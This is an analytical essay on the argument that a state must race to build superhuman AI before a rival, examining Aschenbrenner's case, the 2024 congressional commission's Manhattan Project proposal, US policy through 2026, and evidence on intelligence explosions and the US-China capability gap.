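# Fear of a Rival's Dominance as the Case for National AGI Projects

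## The argument and its premises

The race argument is that a state must be the first to build superhuman AI, because otherwise an adversary will build it and use it to dominate everyone else. People make this argument mostly in the United States, nearly always with China as the adversary. Some proponents want the government to run the effort itself, in a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended such a programme in 2024.

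In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, made an influential version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He grants that a country can fall behind on stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and make up the loss elsewhere. He thinks AI much cleverer than people is different because it would speed up the invention of every other weapon, and "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He illustrates this with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had at best about as many troops and tanks as Iraq, which had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000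 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if progress were fast. He warns that China's Communist Party could use such power to make its rule permanent, and concludes that the United States has to win.

The Gulf War shows how much a one-generation lead in military technology helps against an army without nuclear weapons. But the claim that a lead of a year or two in AI would produce a one-generation lead in weaponry needs separate support.

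### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. A single such system could keep a firm's accounts and design a chemistry experiment, both as well as people trained for the job. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a stricter definition in *Against racing to AGI*, requiring AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. The choice of definition affects the race argument because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a few researchers maintain that AGI has already arrived. If those researchers are right, AGI in their sense has not given anyone world dominance, and a supporter of the race argument must have something more powerful in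 mind.

The argument usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of field mice. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the smartest human ones, completing a century of military invention in less than a decade.

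An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Suppose a company runs a hundred thousand copies of a system as good as its best researchers. The copies design a better system in a few months, and copies of that system need only weeks to design the next. Nobody has seen this happen in full, but Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may be visible in how much AI engineering coding agents now do.

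A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower every rival, including nuclear powers. Much of this literature follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. A better fighter aircraft would be far from enough, but a state would probably have such an advantage if it could find all of a rival's missile submarines and disable the rival's launchers before they were used to fire back.

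The last term, national AGI project, means an effort to build AGI that a government directs, funds or controls, usually by merging or commanding private developers. It need not involve nationalising them outright. In *The Project*, the next chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner expects the leading American companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, which would deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for this. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in Caixin's *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's "Manhattan Project"*, points out that AI developed in the private sector, out of the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. No company was building an atomic bomb in 1941, but a government starting an AGI project now would have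 to take over or combine work already under way.

### The four premises

With these terms the argument is short:

1. The first state to build superhuman AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
2. An adversary is trying to build it first, or soon will.
3. The adversary's dominance would be much worse than one's own.
4. A national project raises the chance of being first.

So the state should start a national project.

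"Superhuman AI" here means AI with whatever level of capability the advantage turns out to require, whether people would call it AGI or superintelligence.

Premise 1 combines several steps. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what experts have published on the subject, describes them as the "dominance doctrine". First, AI systems take over AI research, and progress compounds so that even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its lead in AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as a missile shield good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. Finally, it disarms its rivals or forces them to stop their own AI programmes. Premise 1 requires every step to hold. The steps also assume that the builders can keep superintelligence under control, since otherwise no state has the advantage. The four premises don't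 state this assumption, but Amadori and colleagues treat it as central to the doctrine.

Premise 2 depends heavily on the words "or soon will", which make it partly a forecast. Evidence that China is not racing today weakens the premise but does not refute it. In 2024, Aschenbrenner himself rated Chinese models no better than the second tier of American ones. His case rested on what China would do once its leaders grasped what AGI meant, and on how easily its spies could steal American work.

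Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a selfish reading of premise 3 from a moral one. On the selfish reading, a state would rather dominate than be dominated. They use this reading because it assumes less. It also applies to any state, so a Chinese official could make the same claim about the United States and be equally right. On the moral reading, the world would be much better off if, say, the United States won, because a liberal democracy would be less likely to abuse the advantage. A rival could not adopt this reading as easily, but it is harder to establish because it depends on how a democracy would behave with a power that no democracy has ever held.

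The main support for premise 4 is the risk of espionage. Anyone who copies a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that make it up, in effect has the model. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, written for the consultancy Gladstone AI, judge that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence, and adds that a government could pool the researchers and chips now scattered among competitors, which also bears on who builds AGI first.

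He also argues that no chief executive should have sole command of such a weapon, and that startups under commercial pressure will neglect safety. These reasons for public control would hold even if the United States had no rival in AI, so a person can support nationalising AI without accepting the race argument. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) makes a case of this kind in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, where he objects to leaving a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

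### How Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set it out

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct a closely related view, which they call AGI Racing, in order to argue against it. In their definition a state races if its actions on advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of getting to AGI faster than others. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors down. They find four assumptions behind the view:

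- Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
- Controlling AGI while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
- Some other actor is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

Their list makes feasibility explicit, while the four premises above only assume it. Feasibility matters because there would be no need to hurry if AGI were fifty years away. Their list also improves on the four premises by including control in the assumption about the advantage. But it includes no premise about a national project. AGI Racing is a view about speed, and a government that lifted regulation from private firms and cut off a rival's supply of chips would be racing in this sense without directing a single laboratory. Someone can therefore accept everything on their list and still reject premise 4.

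They also explain why the argument needs the decisive advantage. A race needs a finishing line (there is no race for GDP, as they put it), and domination is the only plausible one here. Many people who doubt that the winner would gain such an advantage still think that progress in AI matters a great deal in international competition, but that alone doesn't make it a race. Coming second is also much less frightening without a decisive advantage, because the other nations could together hold out against the winner and eventually catch up.

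Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then assign payoffs to the choice as a supporter of racing sees it. If neither of two states races, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it makes racing seem inevitable. That conclusion depends on the payoffs, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later revise so that the game becomes a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to.

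### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

"America must not lose to China in AI" can mean at least three things: the United States should keep a general technological lead, it should race to superintelligence through its private firms, or it should build superintelligence in one government project. Each of these positions depends on different premises.

| Conclusion | 1. First builder gains a decisive advantage | 2. Adversary is trying, or soon will | 3. Adversary's dominance is much worse | 4. A national project helps |
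|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a general technological lead | Not needed | Not needed; ordinary competition is enough | Only a weak form: a stronger rival is unwelcome | Not needed |
| Race through private firms | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Build it in one government project | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Keeping a general lead is an old and modest aim. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) described it as the dominant view in American politics at the time, and stressed that a state can pursue it without racing to superintelligence. A recent example is the "Freedom of Action" strategy from the research organisation RAND. According to Jack Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), the strategy aims to secure American advantage, but recommends spending money now to keep options open because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. The options include tools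 for verifying possible international agreements, which would be of little use to a government set on racing.

The case for racing through private firms requires the first three premises, but its supporters can strongly oppose the fourth. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer (2026) lists security among the stock reasons people give for central control of every new technology, and he rejects such control for AI. A reader could agree with him and still want American companies to move as fast as they can.

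The confusion matters because people often use evidence for the modest aim to support the ambitious one. Chinese models are good and chips have military uses, and both facts are reasons to care about a general lead. But they are only weak evidence that the first state to build superintelligence would rule the rest, and they are irrelevant to whether a government would build it faster than companies would.

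### Two kinds of objection

A critic can challenge the argument by denying a premise. They might argue that superintelligence would not defeat nuclear deterrence, or that China is not trying to build it first. Such disputes depend on evidence, so a supporter can respond with better evidence.

The other way to answer the argument is to grant its premises and argue that they also count against racing, which Katzke and Futerman call an internal critique. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and ask what follows. A rival that expects to lose everything has reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system able to defeat every army would be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. The few people in command of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Insisting more strongly on premise 1 doesn't help a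 supporter of racing, because each of these dangers grows with the size of the advantage. Giving up premise 1 removes much of the danger, but it also removes the reason to race.

That does not make the critique decisive, because a reason against racing may still weigh less than the reasons for it. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. It also estimates that, if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that puts its own survival first may consider these outcomes equally bad, in which case it will build. But if an agreement that both sides could verify brought the 20 per cent below 10, the same arithmetic would favour restraint. Supporters of racing reply that the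 risk of losing control could also be reduced. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of two years, rather than two months, would leave time to slow down and make the system safe.

Critics who deny that the advantage exists and also warn of a war over it can seem inconsistent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum avoid this problem by first granting all four assumptions and then disputing two of them. Both objections can also be true, since a rival may attack because it believes in the advantage, even if that belief is false.

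Someone can also share the supporters' aim but doubt the method. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls it essential to stop autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world, but advises the leaders of any American project to stay open to the possibility that racing will not achieve this and to keep the option of abandoning the race. The four premises therefore support starting a state project only if we also assume that it would not cause more harm than it prevents and that no less harmful alternative would work.

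The first questions are who has acted on the argument, whether the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others, whether China is trying to get there first, and whether one government project would do better than several developers. The next are how such a project could harm self-government at home, whether preparing for a race can bring on the race or a war (scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma), and what else a state could do about its fear of a rival.

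## Who has made the argument, and what governments have done

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner's case for a national AGI project is partly a prediction. In *Situational Awareness*, he calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive" and says the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone likes it. He expects the mood in Washington to become sombre around 2026 or 2027, as AI advances and someone demonstrates a frightening capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. He compares this change to March 2020, when the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. He also notes that the atomic bomb project began slowly. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research,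 and the full-scale effort began in December 1941.

Aschenbrenner also uses his prediction to support his advice. He argues that since a government project is coming in any case, it should come early, while there is time to secure the laboratories and teach officials what they are dealing with. This only follows if the project is inevitable. To support this, he imagines a company building literal superintelligence tomorrow and says the federal government would of course step in. It probably would, but it could regulate the company or guard its data centres without starting a national AGI project. He also admits that he isn't confident a government project would cope with the dangers, and complains that hardly anyone has worked out how to organise one.

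His project would include Britain, Japan, South Korea and the core NATO democracies. He models this alliance on the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear work. A wider group of countries, some of them undemocratic, would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the *Situational Awareness* chapter on China, he proposes making Beijing a similar offer, but only once it is clear that the United States will win.

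That chapter also contains his version of premise 3, that the adversary's dominance would be much worse. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know what the right values are, and for that reason wants the power to go to a society that experiments and corrects its errors. He also doesn't claim to know what China's Communist Party would do with superintelligence. But he thinks the risk is too great given its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms. This is a better argument than preferring one's own country, but it assumes that a society would keep correcting its errors once its government held such a weapon.

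His immediate proposals were more modest than the project. He wanted the AI laboratories to tighten their security, build their data centres in the United States and work with the military and intelligence services. Someone who only wanted to keep a general technological lead could support all three.

### Amodei and Altman

The heads of two leading AI companies have made related arguments without asking the state to build anything. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy", an idea he credited to a draft from RAND. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's history of the race narrative, summarises the plan. A group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to the most important chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share in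 AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a coalition with a superior, AI-enhanced military.

Amodei has largely kept to this position. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, he argued in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" that chip controls could decide whether the United States and its allies alone had the most powerful systems. He thought a temporary lead might then become a lasting one, because AI helps to build better AI. A year later, in "The Adolescence of Technology", he still opposed selling advanced chips to China and wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI, but he said much more about abuse at home. He would forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens, and he named AI companies, which include his own, among those that might seize too much power.

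Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a milder case in a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024. He argued that either democracies or authoritarian governments would shape the future of AI, and he wanted an American-led coalition to ensure that democracies did. Under his proposals, companies would go on building the models. He asked for better security, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports, and new international institutions to set norms for AI.

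Amodei accepts something close to premise 1, that the first builder gains a decisive advantage, and wants private firms to win with the help of export controls. Altman's op-ed hardly depends on premise 1, because its argument would equally support keeping a general lead.

### The commission's recommendation

The first of the ten key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

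They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The first standard is AGI in the usual sense and the second is close to superintelligence, so if Congress funded the programme, it would not know which one it was paying for.

The commission recommended two measures. Congress should let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and fund those contracts. The secretary of defense should give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which defence orders American manufacturers fill first. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in early 2025 that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and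 the Apollo programme had also worked through contractors. The commission left the rest to the executive branch and, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* for Reuters, offered no specific investment strategy.

This would still be a national AGI project, because the government would pay for the work with the declared aim of acquiring AGI, but it would be much looser than Aschenbrenner's. Contracts and priority orders might speed the companies up, but they would not by themselves stop the espionage that worried him most.

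Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that China "is racing towards AGI". His fellow commissioner Kuiken was more cautious about the facts. He said Americans should assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

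Kuiken's rule has some historical support, since the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, came years earlier than most American analysts had expected. Under the rule, a government would act as if premise 2, that an adversary is racing, were true, but the rule is not evidence that one is. It would also justify a crash programme in any technology where a rival might be hiding its progress. Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. He replied that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week, and that people would have to confront risks along the way. The first part of his answer is about who should own AGI, which matters only if the owner can control it.

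A year later the commission applied similar reasoning to quantum computing. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. The commissioners presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break today's encryption and was probably concealing its most advanced work. They warned that the first mover could gain an irreversible advantage. None of the first dozen recommendations publicly calls for an AGI programme, but the eighth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is in a classified annex.

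In 2026 the commission wrote more about factories and data. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI, but its subject is how Chinese industry uses AI. Open models, which anyone can download, need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese manufacturers can collect valuable industrial data without the best chips. American limits on training hardware may do little to stop that. In August the commission published a report on China's use of data as a national asset. Kuiken, by then vice-chair, called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, which cited Reuters. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) followed on 18 November, with chapters on data and on the layers of technology that AI depends on. Radio Free Asia counted 30 recommendations and named AI, chips and data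 security as the main themes. Most of this work bears on the modest aim of keeping a general lead, because a contest over industrial data has no end point.

### How the argument reached Washington

American officials talked about an AI race with China well before many of them talked about AGI. Transformer dates the fear to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that if the United States restricted work on technologies such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 the defense secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. The National Security Commission on AI, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in 2021 that the United States was unprepared. It called for a fivefold rise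 in the Pentagon's spending on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

The idea that the race to AGI has a finishing line came mostly from a smaller circle of people who expected AGI soon. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the work behind the Biden administration's October 2022 chip controls to a few officials whose careers had overlapped at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the belief spread among policymakers that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. By January 2025, Axios reporters were writing that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China.

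Much of this history depends on shared employers and funders, which show how an idea could have spread but not how much it changed any decision. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the Georgetown centre, RAND, and a programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Transformer discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. The chip controls came twenty months before Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which praised them, so his essays cannot have started the policy.

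It is harder to say how much the essays mattered afterwards. Ivanka Trump shared them online, and a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* guessed that her sharing them might have mattered more than the commission's recommendation.

### Who gains from it

Companies have cited the race with China when asking for many different things. The fullest account is *When the chips are down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, on which the Transformer article draws heavily. Some companies wanted contracts. The heads of Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for more Pentagon spending to meet the Chinese threat. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir has won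 contracts worth up to $10 billion.

Others have used the argument to seek less regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." Meta funded a group that ran advertisements in 2025 about the AI race with China. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its plans for AI, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

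In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman also told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

Two advocates of a state project have interests of their own. Helberg was a senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive while he sat on the commission, and later became an under secretary of state. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Transformer values the fund at more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy companies, chips and data centres, which would all gain from the building programme he called for.

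Companies with opposite interests both appeal to the need to beat China. Anthropic wants tight chip controls so that China cannot catch up. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called such controls misguided and maintains that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. If the need to beat China can justify both selling the chips and withholding them, it does very little to show which policy is right, and companies can use it to support whatever policy suits them.

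None of this shows that the argument is wrong, since premises 1 and 2 are true or false whoever states them. Aschenbrenner's fund is what one would expect from somebody who believed what he had written and invested accordingly. Kuiken, not Helberg, seems to have brought the idea of a government programme to the commission, and eleven commissioners besides Helberg approved the report. Motive matters most when listeners have to take a speaker's word for something, as they did with Altman's story about a secret Chinese project. Anyone can examine Aschenbrenner's reasoning about what a lead in AI would be worth. The lobbying record is a good reason to ask companies for evidence about China, but it gives almost no indication of whether that evidence will support their claims.

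### What the United States government has done

President Trump's officials have talked about the AI race at least as much as their predecessors, but several of them no longer treat AGI as the goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, described victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. On this view, the country wins by gaining market share abroad for its chips, software and standards.

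America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 follows that view. It has "Winning the Race" on its cover and opens by placing the United States in a race for global dominance. As Transformer summarises it, the administration proposed to remove regulatory barriers, speed up the building of data centres, discourage states from regulating AI and get federal agencies, above all the Pentagon, to buy more of it. These measures would help private companies without merging them or putting them under government command.

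The difference is clearest in chip policy. In the weeks around the plan's release, the administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, an AI chip. This angered national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The commission took the opposite position in November 2025, recommending that Americans stop selling the most powerful chips to Chinese users and rent them out through the cloud instead. It also recommended that the Commerce Department turn its presumption against licensing sensitive exports into a firm policy of refusal. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. The following month, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

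Sacks has defended such sales by arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to develop its own. This makes sense if the contest is about market share, but it makes little sense for a government that believes the first state to reach superintelligence will rule the others, because a rival would need the chips to get there. The administration did hold back Nvidia's newest generation, so it still cared about China's computing power. But its willingness to allow sales of the previous generation suggests that premise 1 was not guiding policy.

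In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy runs the mission and is to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data on one platform, train models for scientific work on them, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. Several leading AI companies have agreed to take part. Like the commission's proposal, the mission has a federal sponsor, private partners and a wartime comparison, but its purpose is to apply AI to problems in energy, science and security. A success would be a new material or a better reactor design, and the companies would continue their own race to AGI.

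On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in November that the order does not change the legal definition of AI. An American official who now speaks of leading the world in super intelligence may therefore mean chatbots and image generators, so the phrase is not evidence that the government is trying to build superintelligence.

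On the same day, companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Aschenbrenner had expected the companies to merge more or less voluntarily, just as they had made earlier voluntary commitments to the White House. The new commitments instead cover how separate companies should check themselves.

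Congress has not created the commission's programme. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese open-weight models, and its first group of recommendations was about building an American alternative. The chairmen compared the danger to that from Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of telephone equipment that was cheap and good enough for American carriers to keep buying it despite official warnings. They fear dependence on a supplier, which is serious but much less so than conquest.

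### Whether any government runs a national AGI project

As of December 2026, no government is publicly running a national AGI project near the scale its advocates have in mind. The American government buys AI from the leading companies, regulates their exports and has obtained promises from them. It does not choose what they train, pay most of the cost or command their researchers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, published in July 2025, treated central control as a scenario and described AI development as mainly private, which it still is. In China, Transformer found no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort would need.

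Because the definition says "funds", a literal reading would include some small cases, such as the government-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, and the institute does not control China's leading developers. A state laboratory like this could exist for decades without giving anyone reason to fear that its government was about to dominate the world.

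A secret project is harder to rule out. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. But a hidden programme large enough to overtake the companies would need many of the same researchers and chips, and rivals competing for both would probably notice them going missing. A smaller classified effort to adapt the companies' models for military use would be much easier to hide, but it would depend on the companies for those models.

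Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true. A frightening demonstration or a large theft of model weights could change minds in Washington as quickly as he expects. For now, the government assumes in its plans that several companies will keep competing to build the most powerful systems.

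## Could the first state to build superintelligence dominate the others?

Premise 1 holds that the first state to build superhuman AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. For that to happen, four things have to happen in turn:

1. AI speeds up AI research. AI systems must be able to do most of what AI researchers do, and the extra research must keep yielding better AI.
2. The lead widens. The leader's systems must pull further ahead, and rivals must fail to copy them or interfere.
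3. The leader turns better AI into new weapons or cyber tools. It must design, build and deploy them before its rivals find an answer.
4. The rival's nuclear deterrent fails. The leader must be able to destroy, disable or intercept nearly all of the rival's weapons, and must be confident enough of this to act on it.

The whole sequence is less likely than any one step. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should give the whole sequence a 41 per cent chance. At 50 per cent for each step, the chance falls to 6 per cent. A government might still worry about a 6 per cent chance that a rival could conquer it, and that is a reason to insure against the danger. But most advocates of racing write as though the advantage were close to certain.

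### Whether AI research feeds on itself

The first step has partly happened. In autumn 2026, METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The notice adds that much of that evidence could be interpreted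 in several ways.

An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner. A doubling of research speed is not enough, because research could continue at that pace for years without getting any faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the requirement into three links: better AI has to supply more research labour, more labour has to produce more effective research, and more research has to produce better AI. He thinks the evidence for the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure of the second, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and even a million AI researchers would get little done if they were all waiting for the same chips. The speed-up so far rules out the view that a shortage of chips would hold everything back from the start, but it could still do so later. Davidson now expects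 full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion after it.

An intelligence explosion could increase the leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. Suppose a rival follows the same growth curve six months behind. The leader would be about 1.4 times as capable as the rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

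Dominance is therefore much less likely if AI improves slowly. A rival would have time to learn the leader's methods, hire people who know them, and use its own slightly older systems to prepare defences. New military tools would also arrive a few at a time, so the rival could respond to each before facing the next. It could even sabotage or attack the leader's programme. Rendall and colleagues note that slow development would allow states and societies to adapt, whereas an intelligence explosion could deliver superintelligence before they had adapted. So Premise 1 depends at least as much on a forecast of how fast AI will improve as on any claim about what superintelligence could do.

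### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the American lead over China at four to nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capability index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In September, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that Western experts generally put the lead at around six months.

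America's lead seemed to disappear for a few weeks in the summer, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which is programming the parts of software that users see. CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart then tested the model's hacking skills and found them significantly below those of the newest frontier systems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the mismatch may be due to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This lets a company pick up a rival's skills without repeating its research. If the explanation is right, Chinese models may look closest to the frontier in everyday uses and be further behind in the skills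 that matter most for a conflict.

The gap has probably narrowed since early 2025, but it is not clear that it is still narrowing. The British institute estimated that open models, the best of which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). By late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

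Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3 per cent. These figures compare test scores, and two models a few points apart can differ a great deal in what they can do, so a gap of 3 per cent is not necessarily smaller than one of seven months.

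The United States' lead over China is far larger in computing power than in model quality. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. If two countries have equally good models and one has five times the computing power, it can run about five times as many copies. Once AI systems do most of the research, that advantage could matter more than having a model that is a few months ahead.

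### What a six-month lead is worth

METR's measure of progress makes it possible to put a number on such a lead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate the "time horizon" of AI models: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a rival is on the same trend but *m* months behind, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of

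2^(*m*/3.6)

A six-month lead gives an exponent of 1.67 and a factor of about 3.2. The best public models now reach about 27 hours, so a model six months behind would reach about eight and a half. The leader could hand over a job that takes a skilled programmer more than three working days, compared with about one day's work for the rival. Epoch's smallest gap, four months, would give a factor of 2.2, and its largest, 14 months, would give nearly 15.

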